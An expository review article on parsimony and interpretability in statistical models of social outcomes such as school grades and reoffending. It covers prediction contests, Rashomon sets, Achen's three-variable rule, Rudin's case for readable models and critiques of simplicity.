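# Parsimony and interpretability in models of social outcomes

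## What counts as a simple, interpretable or explanatory model

Social scientists build statistical models of outcomes such as school grades, eviction and reoffending, partly to predict them and partly to understand why they happen. Parsimony is the preference for the simpler of two such models. This centuries-old idea, usually called Ockham's razor, also has practical appeal in social research because a court or a child-protection agency can more easily read a model with few parts. Researchers disagree about whether a readable model also gives a true account of the social world. Some of the disagreement is about words, since "simple" and "interpretable" each have two meanings in this literature, and people often write "explain" when they have only shown that a model predicts.

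### Predicting a child's grades

One prediction task can illustrate most of the definitions in this section. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families who had a child in a large American city around the year 2000. One outcome was the child's grade point average at age 15, which was based on self-reported grades in English, history, maths and science and could range from 1.00 to 4.00. For each family, the teams had 12,942 features, or measured inputs to a model. These ranged from parents' income to teachers' reports and test scores, all from the years between the child's birth and age nine.

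A modeller could also ignore nearly all of this. The organisers built a model of their own with four features: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, plus one measure from age nine of the outcome or of something close to it. For grades they used linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results:

predicted grade = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

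The x's are the features and the b's are the coefficients. A category such as marital status is coded as zero or one. A coefficient is the amount by which the predicted grade changes when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. If the coefficient on the mother's schooling were 0.05 per year, two children who were the same on the other three features but whose mothers differed by four years of schooling would have predicted grades 0.2 apart.

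The coefficients come from the training cases, here 2,121 families whose age-15 outcomes the teams could see. Linear regression picks the coefficients that make the squared errors on those cases as small as possible. The organisers kept back the outcomes of the other families, and these held-out cases matter more, because a model can match its training cases simply by storing them. Predictive adequacy is accuracy on cases that the modeller did not use to build the model. The usual measure of it in this field is held-out R²:

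R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Both sums run over the held-out cases, where yᵢ is a child's actual grade, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average grade among the training cases. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than guessing the training average for everybody, and a negative value means it does worse.

Some real grades show how the sum works. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families, none of them among the training cases. The paper gives the actual and predicted grades for three of the children. Suppose the training average was 2.95, the only invented number in the table.

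| Child | Actual grade | Predicted grade | Squared error of the model | Squared error of guessing 2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 1.75 | 3.15 | 1.96 | 1.44 |
| Lola | 3.75 | 3.04 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Hennessey | 1.25 | 2.71 | 2.13 | 2.89 |
| Total | | | 4.59 | 4.97 |

Held-out R² for these three children is 1 − 4.59/4.97, or about 0.08. The model's prediction is closer than the average for Lola and Hennessey but farther off for Charles. Three children are too few to test a model, and these three are an especially poor test because Lundberg and colleagues deliberately sought out families where the prediction had missed badly. Over all the held-out children, the best entry in the contest reached an R² of 0.19, which means its squared error was about a fifth lower than that from guessing the average.

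Lundberg and colleagues divide the remaining error into irreducible error and learning error. Children who are identical on every feature in the model still differ in their grades, and no model restricted to those features can predict these differences, which make up the irreducible error. The learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the group's true average grade. Using thousands of features instead of four reduces the irreducible error because it splits the children into finer groups, but it can increase the learning error because each group then contains fewer children from whom to estimate an average. Even if all 12,942 features were yes-or-no answers, they would allow 2 to the power of 12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

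Researchers therefore rarely look at R² alone. They compare the complex model with a simple benchmark model, such as the organisers' four-feature regression, which came close to the best entries. The difference in held-out R² is the complex model's skill, a term from weather forecasting, where forecasts are compared with the rule that tomorrow will be like today. Skill is only as informative as the benchmark. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted the height of the same study's children at 15 with an R² of 0.62, against 0.33 for a benchmark that used only the child's sex, a skill of 0.29. When they added the child's height percentile at age nine to the benchmark, it also reached 0.62, so the skill fell to about zero.

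### Few parts or little flexibility

The number of features is only one way to measure a model's simplicity. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of parsimony that scientists tend to conflate. Parsimony by components means having few meaningful parts, such as features, causes or mechanisms. By this measure, a model with four features is simpler than one with 12,942. Parsimony by constraints means having little flexibility, so that the model could fit only a narrow range of possible data. A model that predicts every child will have the same grade at 15 as they had at nine is extremely constrained, since almost any real set of grades would contradict it.

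In ordinary regression, each added feature increases both the number of components and the model's flexibility, because its adjustable coefficient lets the model fit more patterns. Other models can have many components but little flexibility. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter. It has many theoretical parts but very little flexibility, because its predictions are extremely precise and a measurement that conflicted with the theory would be easy to recognise.

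The reverse case is stranger. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, writes down a smooth curve with a single adjustable number, α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a data point in a list (0, 1, 2 and so on) and τ is a fixed setting that controls how precisely the curve should match each point. With a suitable α, the curve reproduces any list of numbers. Boué uses it to draw animals, generate small colour pictures and play back a voice saying "Hello world".

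The trick is easier to see in decimals than in Boué's binary. The grades 3.1, 2.4 and 3.8 can be stored in a single number, 0.312438, by writing their digits in a row after a decimal point. The first two digits give the first grade. Multiplying by 100 and dropping everything to the left of the point leaves 0.2438, which begins with the second grade. Repeating the step leaves 0.38, the third. The single number stores all the grades, and the formula extracts them one at a time. Boué does the same with binary digits, where doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and then uses the sine function to turn a jagged rule into a smooth one.

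Boué's curve has only one adjustable number, α, so by a count of parameters it is as simple as a fitted model can be. Judged by how far it constrains the data, it is about as complex as a model can be, because it can fit any dataset. Boué fitted the curve to 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, using an α with roughly 230 decimal digits. From the 96th day onwards, which the fit had not included, the curve jumped about at random. The length of α suggests that a fitted model's complexity is better measured by the length of the description it needs than by its number of parameters. By that measure the curve is no simpler than the data, since α is as long as the data it stores.

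Real models of social outcomes are never this perverse, but they have a milder version of the same problem. A researcher who reports a model with "only five features" has described its components but not how flexibly it combines them. The features could enter a linear equation or a very flexible curve with every possible interaction among them, and the reader needs to know which before judging how much weight to give the fit.

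### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Dubova and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of interpretability. Intrinsic interpretability is how well a person can understand what the model itself does, and external interpretability is how much the model's parts reveal about the real process it represents.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sets out a strict test of intrinsic interpretability that he calls simulatability. A person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once, which in practice means working through every calculation from the input data and the model's parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. The four-feature regression passes because it requires only a few multiplications and a sum. A regression on all 12,942 features uses the same arithmetic but fails because nobody can keep that many coefficients in mind. Lipton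 concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since linear models, lists of rules and decision trees (charts of successive yes-or-no questions) can all grow until they are harder to follow than a compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude.

A person may be able to follow one child's path through a large decision tree in half a dozen steps without understanding the tree as a whole, so the tree may pass the test for someone checking one prediction but fail it for someone trying to understand the whole model. Lipton also describes a looser standard, decomposability, which requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. A coefficient on the mother's education meets this standard, at least on the surface, but Boué's α does not,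 even though it is a single number.

When a model is too large to meet either standard, analysts often turn to a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account of the model's behaviour produced after the model is built. In one common method, they take a single case, vary its inputs slightly, and fit a small linear model to the resulting changes in the complex model's predictions. The complex model keeps its accuracy, but the explanation describes it only near that case, and Lipton warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading.

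A person can follow every step of a regression and still draw a false conclusion about the world from its coefficients. In an example from Lipton, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Old age is a confounder here, a feature that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If old people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to fall ill, a model without age, though smaller and easier to read than one with it, can make a useful vaccine look harmful.

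A mediator, unlike a confounder, is a feature through which a cause acts on the outcome. Dubova and colleagues cite an analysis of LEGO set prices in which the recommended minimum age has a positive, negative or no relation to price, depending on whether the model includes mediators such as the number and weight of the pieces. Sets for older children may cost more because they have more pieces, and the pattern may be quite different among sets with equal contents. Leaving out a confounder gives a wrong estimate of an effect, whereas adding a mediator changes what the coefficient measures, because it removes the part of the effect that runs through the mediator. If a mother's education improves her child's grades partly by raising the family's income, the coefficient on education will shrink once income enters the model, although education matters as much as before.

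Many such errors come from misspecification, which means that a model can't represent the process that produced the data, no matter what data it is given. For example, a straight-line model of schooling and grades is misspecified if only earning a diploma makes a difference. More data would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the slope still wouldn't describe the real relationship. Simple models are more likely to be misspecified than flexible ones, and the people who build them often knowingly accept that risk.

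### Predicting and explaining

A model has explanatory adequacy if it is right about why an outcome occurs and how the outcome would differ if a cause were changed. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, attributes the difference between explanatory and predictive adequacy to the gap between concepts and measurements. A theory relates abstract constructs such as poverty or trust, but a dataset contains only measured stand-ins for them. A researcher who wants to explain an outcome tries to make the statistical model match the theory's causal claims, while one who wants to predict new values can use any feature that helps, whether or not it is a cause.

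Lipton repeats a well-known medical case in which a model's predictions were accurate under existing care but would have been dangerous as a guide to whom to treat first. The model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. Patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive.

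An outcome can also be explained even if it could not have been predicted. Charles, whose grades fell far below the predicted 3.15, usually did his online schooling upstairs, supervised by his parents. In the one term the survey happened to record, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then ended the arrangement and his grades recovered. This account is convincing, though it rests on a family's recollection, and the drop in his grades could not have been predicted from anything measured by age nine.

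In such cases, the interviews supply a mechanism, meaning the people, actions and relations through which a cause brings about a social outcome. Lola's family had little stability when she was small, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents' address let her enrol at a better school. Saying that "social support" raised her grades names a cause, while the neighbour's help and the grandparents' address show how that cause may have worked.

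Social theory is more general. Radford and Joseph (2020), in *Theory In, Theory Out*, use the term for scientifically defined constructs, such as race, class, family and institution, together with what research has established about their causes and consequences. One theory they discuss treats race as an identity that political, economic and social forces continually reshape, so that who counts as Black or White in the United States, and the consequences of being classified that way, have changed over time. A modeller who accepts this theory will not interpret the coefficient on the mother's race in the four-feature model as the effect of a fixed personal trait.

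Researchers who accept all these distinctions still disagree about how to build a model, and four views recur:

- Simplicity aids explanation, because people can understand, check and criticise a model with few parts.
- Simplicity is a poor guide, as Dubova and colleagues argue, because a model can be easy to read and wrong about the world.
- Social theory should choose the features, which is Radford and Joseph's position, because neither a small number of features nor a good fit shows that they are the right ones.
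- Complex models should test simple theories, an approach that Shmueli supports, because a theory whose predictions fall far short of the best achievable ones is probably missing something.

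## The case that simpler models explain better

People who prefer simple models of social life argue that an explanation has to leave out most of the world, that researchers can check only a small model thoroughly, and that a small model predicts about as well as a large one on many social problems. They rarely claim that social life itself is simple.

### Leaving out what makes no difference

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known version of the argument that simpler models explain better in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. According to a later Cambridge volume about the essay, published under the same title, it remains the most cited and most controversial piece of writing on method in twentieth-century economics. Friedman held that a hypothesis is important if it "explains" much by little, by picking out a few crucial elements from a mass of detail and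 yielding valid predictions from those alone. For example, he proposed that leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one deliberately sought as much sunlight as its neighbours allow. That single assumption predicts that leaves will grow more densely on the sunny side of many kinds of tree. Leaves do not deliberate, but Friedman judged a hypothesis by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions.

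Friedman put "explains" in quotation marks, and his standard is closer to predicting well than to explaining well. The philosopher Michael Strevens makes a stronger claim for simplicity in *Depth* (2008), where he argues that a good explanation contains only what made a difference to the outcome. To find what made a difference, he starts with a true and detailed causal account from which the outcome follows, then removes facts or makes them vaguer as long as the outcome still follows. Mars exerted a slight gravitational pull on Rasputin while he was being murdered, but he would have died without it, so the explanation of his death should leave Mars out.

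The same procedure would simplify an account of an eviction. Suppose a tenant owed $2,140 and the landlord would have gone to court over any debt above $500. The exact sum made no difference, so the better explanation is that the debt was over $500, which also covers the landlord's other tenants. To limit how vague an explanation may become, Strevens requires every situation that fits the description to lead to the outcome through the same kind of causal process, so "the tenant either owed money or had insulted the landlord" would not count as one explanation.

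*Fuck Nuance* (Healy 2017) argues that sociologists too often respond to a theory by asking whether things aren't more complicated than that. They always are, because theorists make theories by leaving out detail, and the question doesn't show that they left out the wrong detail. Healy describes three "nuance traps": adding ever finer description, extending a conceptual framework until it has a place for everything, and displaying one's own sensitivity to the richness of social life. The 2015 draft compares sociologists who do the third to connoisseurs. The second trap particularly damages parsimony by constraints, because no observation can conflict with a framework that has a category for every possible finding. Healy's complaint is narrower than his title suggests, since his opening paragraph, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do we overvalue nuance?* (2015), objects to demands for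 more nuance given the problems sociology faces now.

These arguments favour simplicity in a finished explanation. Strevens's procedure begins with a true causal account. A researcher with a survey and a long list of features doesn't have one, and can't yet tell which features make a difference and which, like the pull of Mars, don't.

### Three variables and a thorough check

Achen (2002) proposed a rule for political scientists in *Toward a New Political Methodology*: "A statistical specification with more than three explanatory variables is meaningless." The rule applies only where no formal theory, such as a mathematical model of how voters decide, determines the form of the equation.

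Achen favours simpler models because they take less work to check. A regression on a dozen features returns a dozen coefficients whether or not its assumptions hold. Unless the researcher specifies otherwise, it assumes that each feature has a straight-line effect that is the same for everybody. Achen wants researchers to test these assumptions with plots and cross-tabulations (tables that break down the outcome by two or more features at once).

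Achen's main example is the finding that educated Americans are more likely to support liberal abortion laws. He asks whether this holds among Protestant evangelicals, and complains that political scientists had not published the table that would show this. Suppose that in secular households, support is 30 points higher among educated people than among others, but among evangelicals it is 10 points lower. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, with equal shares of educated people in each, the regression estimate would be plus 10 points, which is true of neither group. Adding a zero-or-one feature for religion would let the overall level of support differ between the groups, but the model would still have a single education effect for both.

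Achen is just as demanding about a finding on turnout. A 1994 analysis of American voters suggested that education, age and other influences affect turnout most among people with about a 40% chance of voting. He wants to see whether the turnout gap between people who attended college and those who only finished high school is largest at that point. He then wants the same check for the gaps between forty-year-olds and thirty-year-olds, and between states with and without election-day registration.

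Achen bases the number three on experience. He says that two features are usually easy to study closely, three are demanding, and four are so hard that almost nobody does the work properly. The number of pairs that might interact also rises quickly, from three pairs with three features to 66 with twelve.

Achen recommends meeting the rule by cutting the sample, not by deleting features until three remain. *The ART of Control* (Blackwell 2013) calls the rule "insanely misleading" because it is easy to misread as permission to delete features, and explains that Achen does not think three controls are enough for most datasets. Achen would rather see a study that gets the causal pattern among Black Protestants roughly right and ignores everyone else than one that includes every group and gets them all wrong. This leaves a smaller sample and less precise estimates. Achen still recommended the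 rule in a later lecture (*Palpating the Cat*), alongside patient data analysis and deep knowledge of the politics.

Restricting the sample removes only the confounders that define the groups. Income still varies among Black Protestants and may influence both their education and their views. Achen gives a good reason to distrust a large regression that nobody has checked, but a small regression also needs checking before it can be trusted, and no table can reveal a confounder that the survey did not measure.

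### Adding up features without fitting weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes simplified models differently, by keeping several features but not estimating their weights. He put the features on a common scale and added or subtracted each one as common sense suggested. Dawes called such a model "improper" because its weights are not chosen to minimise errors on any data. These sums generally predicted better than expert judges, and in forecasting graduate students' grades they did slightly better on new cases than a regression with fitted weights. He also reported that how happy couples said they were tracked how often they had sex minus how often they argued.

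Equal weights can outperform fitted weights because fitted weights contain estimation error. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that this happens when data are limited and the error in the estimated weights is larger than the true differences in importance among the features. Dawes's model has as many components as the regression it is compared with, but it is far more constrained because the data cannot change its weights.

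Lin and colleagues extend the argument to models fitted in one place or period and applied in another. Suppose data from one city show a bend in the relation between rent and eviction, and at a certain rent the bend adds 10 points to the risk. In a second city the straight-line part of the relation is the same, but the bend adds only 4 points. A flexible model that learned the bend in the first city overestimates the risk in the second by 6 points, while a straight-line model underestimates it by 4. The errors would be equal if the second city's bend were half the size of the first's. Their more general proof shows that the linear model has the smaller squared error whenever less than half of the nonlinear pattern carries over. The flexible model does better if the pattern is stable, and both models will be inaccurate if the linear relation changes between cities.

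Dawes's result can be used both for and against the claim that simpler models explain better. Nobody believes that test scores and past grades matter exactly equally, so a model that weights them equally can predict well even though its user thinks the weights are wrong.

### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defends simple models mainly as tools for making decisions. In a widely read 2019 paper, she argues that interpretable models should replace black boxes where a decision can deprive someone of liberty or harm their health. A black box is a model whose workings people can't follow, either because they are too complicated or because the owner keeps them secret. Rudin also rejects keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. A judge who can see each item in a short risk score can notice that someone entered the wrong number of past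 offences.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces her view to a project her team began in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The team used dispatchers' typed notes and records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, the counterpart of linear regression for yes-or-no outcomes. But the power company's engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem, which led to better predictions.

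The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict. Rudin replies that he compared complex models only with linear ones and with decision trees built by a 1984 method that did not search for the best tree. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. A linear model of reoffending must change the predicted score by the same amount for each year of age, while in an additive model the risk can fall and then level off. An additive model may have many more than three features, so Rudin's standard is much looser than Achen's.

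Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, told Breiman that he saw no conflict between accuracy and interpretability. His models with 27 to 36 features had all performed equally well on held-out cases, and a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy outcomes, meaning those with a large irreducible error.

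Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that the loss of accuracy from using a readable model is often small but not always zero. Both measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case in which the outcome occurred above one in which it did not. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 against 0.900 for an additive model, which the paper treats as a real loss and as evidence against Rudin. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), a compact model closed much of the gap to three stronger competitors with 14 to 28 times fewer fitted components. The best competitor was also an additive model, but its 3,273 table entries, though easy to look up one at a time, would hardly fit on Rudin's index card.

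### Why noisy outcomes leave room for a simple model

Rudin and two colleagues have also tried to show mathematically why a simple model should so often be good enough. The argument in Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, starts from the fact that many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well. Breiman had named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains all the nearly best models:

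Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the average error of model f on the training cases, and f* is the model in F with the smallest average error. The Rashomon set contains every model in F whose average error is at most θ above that of f*. If L is the share of cases a model gets wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the set.

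A small class of models is more likely to contain a good one when the Rashomon ratio is high. Suppose F contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are in the Rashomon set, and someone picks 526 at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of missing the set, so the chance that all of them miss is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or half a percent. The 526 models therefore almost certainly include a good one. If 5% of the models in F were good, 104 picks would give about the same assurance, and if only 0.1% were good, it would take 5,156.

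Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, so they add an argument from approximation. They assume that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and that small changes in a model's predictions change its error only slightly. If the set is large enough to contain a complex model and everything in its neighbourhood, it must also contain that model's simple neighbour. If it contains several neighbourhoods that don't overlap, it must contain at least one simple model in each.

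For example, any model that predicts school grades between 1 and 4 lies within 0.15 of a model that predicts only ten different grades, because the range divides into ten bands 0.3 wide and moving a prediction to the middle of its band changes it by at most 0.15. If changes that small keep the error within the tolerance, the ten-grade model is also in the Rashomon set. It may still be hard to read, because the rule that sorts children into bands could depend on thousands of features. The theorem guarantees that the Rashomon set contains a model from any simpler class that satisfies its assumptions, so a researcher who wants a model with few features has to show that the class of such models satisfies them.

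The remaining step is to show why social data should have large Rashomon sets. Suppose one model gets 10% of cases wrong and another 15%, and then chance reverses the recorded outcome in 20% of cases. A reversal turns right predictions into wrong ones and wrong into right:

new error = old error × 0.8 + (1 − old error) × 0.2

The error rates become 26% and 29%, so the gap between the models shrinks from five points to three. With a tolerance of four points, the weaker model now belongs to the Rashomon set, although neither model has changed.

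Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route that runs through the analyst's own choices:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. For the first model above, the variance of the error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. More variable errors make performance on the training cases a worse guide to performance on new ones.
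3. An analyst who tests on held-out cases notices this and switches to a simpler class of models. When the researchers added noise to real datasets, the depth of decision tree that did best in such tests fell.
4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio. The researchers found this in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions, because bad trees multiply much faster than good ones as depth increases.

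The size of a Rashomon set is hard to observe directly, but the set is probably large if several quite different methods reach about the same accuracy without overfitting. In that case, a search for a readable model is likely to succeed. The contest to predict children's grades fits this pattern, since a four-feature regression came close to the best of 160 entries.

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is not noisy, because the right answer for a given photograph never varies, and very complex neural networks do far better than simple models on problems like this. But whether a social outcome is noisy depends partly on what the survey measured. Charles's fall in grades was indistinguishable from chance in a model with no data on the video games in the basement. Better data could remove some of the noise and so weaken the case for a simple model.

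Recent work has made Rashomon sets easier to use. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that recovers almost the full Rashomon set of small decision trees with orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods. People who know the subject can then choose among the good trees instead of accepting the one an algorithm happens to return. *ArborEnum* (2026) handles features such as age or income without first cutting them into yes-or-no bands, and shows that coarse bands can hide both good trees and important features. *Falling Trees* (2026) reviews how other researchers have searched Rashomon sets for models that are also fair, robust or protective of privacy.

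### An accurate simple model need not be the true one

This shows that an accurate simple model often exists, but not that the model describes how the outcome comes about. Breiman originally used the Rashomon effect to argue against that inference, because two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, and both models can pass all the usual tests while implying different mechanisms. The more models fit equally well, the less any one model's fit reveals about causes. A readable model drawn from a large Rashomon set may leave out a true cause because another feature carries the same information.

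Defenders of the argument largely concede this. Semenova, Rudin and Parr write that the goal in machine learning is to predict well on new cases, not necessarily to find the truth. Rudin says a model can be interpretable without being causal. Her example is past crimes, which help predict reoffending but in her view do not cause it. A judge can use such a model to estimate risk, but not to work out what would reduce it.

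Models disagree more in some Rashomon sets than in others. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks in batches of 100, changing one source of randomness at a time, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. Networks that made the same prediction for the same case sometimes appeared to rely on different features. But larger Rashomon sets did not consistently show more disagreement about predictions or features. Researchers would have to compare the models in a set to learn whether they offer rival explanations or minor variations on one.

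When the data cannot decide between models, preferring the simpler one helps researchers find the truth only if the truth is simple, and they are usually trying to find out whether it is. In *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022) analysed this mathematically. They compared a learner that only minimises its errors with one that also minimises a penalty for complexity, and asked how many examples each needs to pick the family of models that contains the true process. The penalty can reduce that number if the true process is simple and increase it if the process is complex.

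Rudin's own solution is to use separate methods to find out which features matter and to estimate what each one does. For the first, she and her colleagues fit many good models to many resampled versions of the data and look at how each feature's importance varies across them. For the second, they match each case with others that are almost identical except for the feature under study, and compare the outcomes. A reader can inspect the matched cases one by one and so follow the reasoning even without a simple model. But matched families may still differ in something the survey did not record, and matching can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the feature.

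## The case that simplicity is a poor guide to explanation

Critics of parsimony argue, and its defenders concede, that a simple model can predict well and still be wrong about causes. Critics add that simplifying a model requires assumptions, for instance that people's preferences never change or that every year of schooling has the same effect. If such an assumption is false, the model may be easy to read and still misrepresent the world.

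### What economists left out

In *Against Parsimony*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1984) made this criticism of his own discipline. Economics rested on a very sparse picture of people as isolated, self-interested individuals who weigh the costs and benefits of each option before they choose. Economists had extended this picture to crime, the family, collective action and democracy. Hirschman thought this had been productive but had also exposed the picture's weaknesses, and he proposed three ways to complicate it.

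Hirschman used the distinction between first-order preferences, which are what a person wants, and second-order preferences, which are what the person would like to want, to criticise economists who would rather put a price on antisocial behaviour than forbid it. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and wish they didn't. Suppose dumping rubbish in a wood saves a household $30. If the town charges $20 for dumping, the household will dump and pay. If the town instead bans dumping, and the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is $20, a sparse model predicts the same behaviour because it includes only the cost. Hirschman argued that a law also stigmatises what it forbids, and so can change people's values. Some households may come to dislike dumping and stop, even though it would still save them $10. A model with fixed preferences can't represent that change, whatever data it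 is given.

According to *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)* (2016), a chapter on Hirschman as a behavioural economist, later experiments broadly support many of his complications, particularly the idea that people's preferences change when they reflect on them. But a theory in which preferences can change is also more flexible, and a careless researcher could attribute any surprising behaviour to a change of values. Healy saw this danger in frameworks with a place for everything. Hirschman's complication improves an explanation only if someone measures the change in values separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

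### Readable and wrong

Dubova and colleagues make the general argument that simplifying a model restricts the patterns it can represent, and that a wrong restriction leaves the model misspecified.

The earlier example, in which a mother's schooling matters only if she earns a diploma, shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose that children's grades average 2.7 if their mothers had 10 or 11 years of schooling, and 3.1 if their mothers had 12 or 13 years and therefore a diploma. A straight line fitted to four equally large groups rises by 0.16 a year. The line looks successful because it is easy to read and accounts for 80% of the variation between the group averages. Yet a programme that persuaded girls to stay for an eleventh year and then leave would not raise their children's grades at all, though the line predicts a rise of 0.16. A programme that took girls from the eleventh year to a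 diploma would raise their children's grades by 0.4, two and a half times what the line predicts.

A model with one step at twelve years of schooling would be as easy to read as the line, so the line fails because it imposes the wrong restriction, not because it is simple. But the researcher doesn't know beforehand which simple model is right. A more flexible model, with a separate average for each year of schooling, would have revealed the step.

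A misspecified model can also produce patterns that aren't there. Dubova and colleagues cite work on brain recordings in which simple models showed oscillations when the activity was only drifting slowly across space and time. They suspect that much of psychology and social science has a related problem, because its models leave out population, place and period, which many researchers in those fields consider important influences on behaviour.

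They also concede that there is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending, or the outcomes in the grade-prediction contest, better than simple ones. But they warn against treating this as evidence about society. When people differ in many ways that nobody measured, a straight-line trend may be all that can be found in the data, even if the real relationships are intricate. The same warning applies to Rudin's argument from noise, because noise helps a simple model match more complex ones by hiding the detail that would have shown the simple model to be wrong.

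### More parameters than data

Statisticians have long had another reason to keep models small. A model with many parameters can overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in its training cases and so predicts new cases badly. On the traditional view, adding parameters at first reduces error on new cases, because the model captures more of the real pattern, but eventually increases it, because the model captures more of the noise.

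Research over the past decade has shown that this is only part of the curve. If the modeller keeps adding parameters after the model fits every training case exactly, the error on new cases can fall again, a phenomenon called double descent. Dubova and colleagues illustrate it with noisy points scattered around a cubic function. A straight line is too simple to fit the points. An equation with powers of x up to the third predicts well, one with powers up to the twentieth predicts badly, and one with powers up to the thousandth predicts well again.

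A toy case shows how extra parameters can make a model's predictions more stable. Suppose a model has to reproduce one child's grade exactly. The grade is 1 point above average and the child's only feature has the value 0.1, so the weight on the feature must be 10. A second child whose feature is 0.3 then gets a prediction 3 points above average, so a small difference of 0.2 in the feature becomes a difference of 2 points in the grade. If the model also has a second feature, which equals 1 for both children, infinitely many pairs of weights reproduce the first child's grade. Common fitting methods, if they start from weights of zero, arrive at the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is about 0.1 and 0.99. The second child's prediction is then 1.02 points above average. The larger model's predictions are more stable because it can fit the data without extreme weights.

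So a model with many parameters can be less flexible than it looks, because the fitting method can impose constraints that aren't in the equation, just as Boué's one-parameter curve was more flexible than it looked. This removes a standard objection to large models, but it doesn't show that they explain anything. In the illustration, the cubic equation did as well as the one with a thousand powers, and only the cubic resembled the process that generated the points. Dubova and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well such oversized models carry over to entirely new settings, where Lin and colleagues found an advantage for linear models.

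### What a simpler explanation gains and loses

Much of the dispute about whether simple models explain "better" comes from treating explanatory power as a single quantity. The philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski split it into five dimensions in 2010. Knowles and Saatsi (2019), in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, summarise the idea behind them, which is that an explanation tells people how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. Explanations can then be better or worse in these respects:

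- Non-sensitivity is how far the causes could vary before the explanation broke down.
- Precision is how finely the explanation distinguishes what happened from what might have happened instead.
- Factual accuracy is how much of what it states is true.
- Integration is how well it connects with other theories.
- Cognitive salience is how easily a person can follow the reasoning and see its implications and limits.

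The straight line through the grades does very well on cognitive salience. It provides an immediate estimate of what one more year of the mother's schooling would have done, but the estimate is wrong at every step from 10 to 13 years. The statement that children of more educated mothers tend to get higher grades is true and even easier to grasp, but it is less precise, because it doesn't show whether the eleventh year or the twelfth matters more. The table of averages by year is accurate and precise, and with four rows it is still readable, but a table for four features that each take ten values would have 10,000 rows.

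Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, distinguishes an explanation's factive qualities, which concern how it relates to the world, from its pragmatic ones, which concern how it relates to the people who use it. Cognitive salience is pragmatic, but it still matters. In an example from Knowles and Saatsi, a philosopher keeps failing to divide 23 ideas evenly among three sections of a paper because 23 is not divisible by three. Someone could convey the same information without arithmetic, but nobody could use that version to work out what would happen with 304 ideas. People can answer few of their questions with an explanation they can't reason with, even if it is true.

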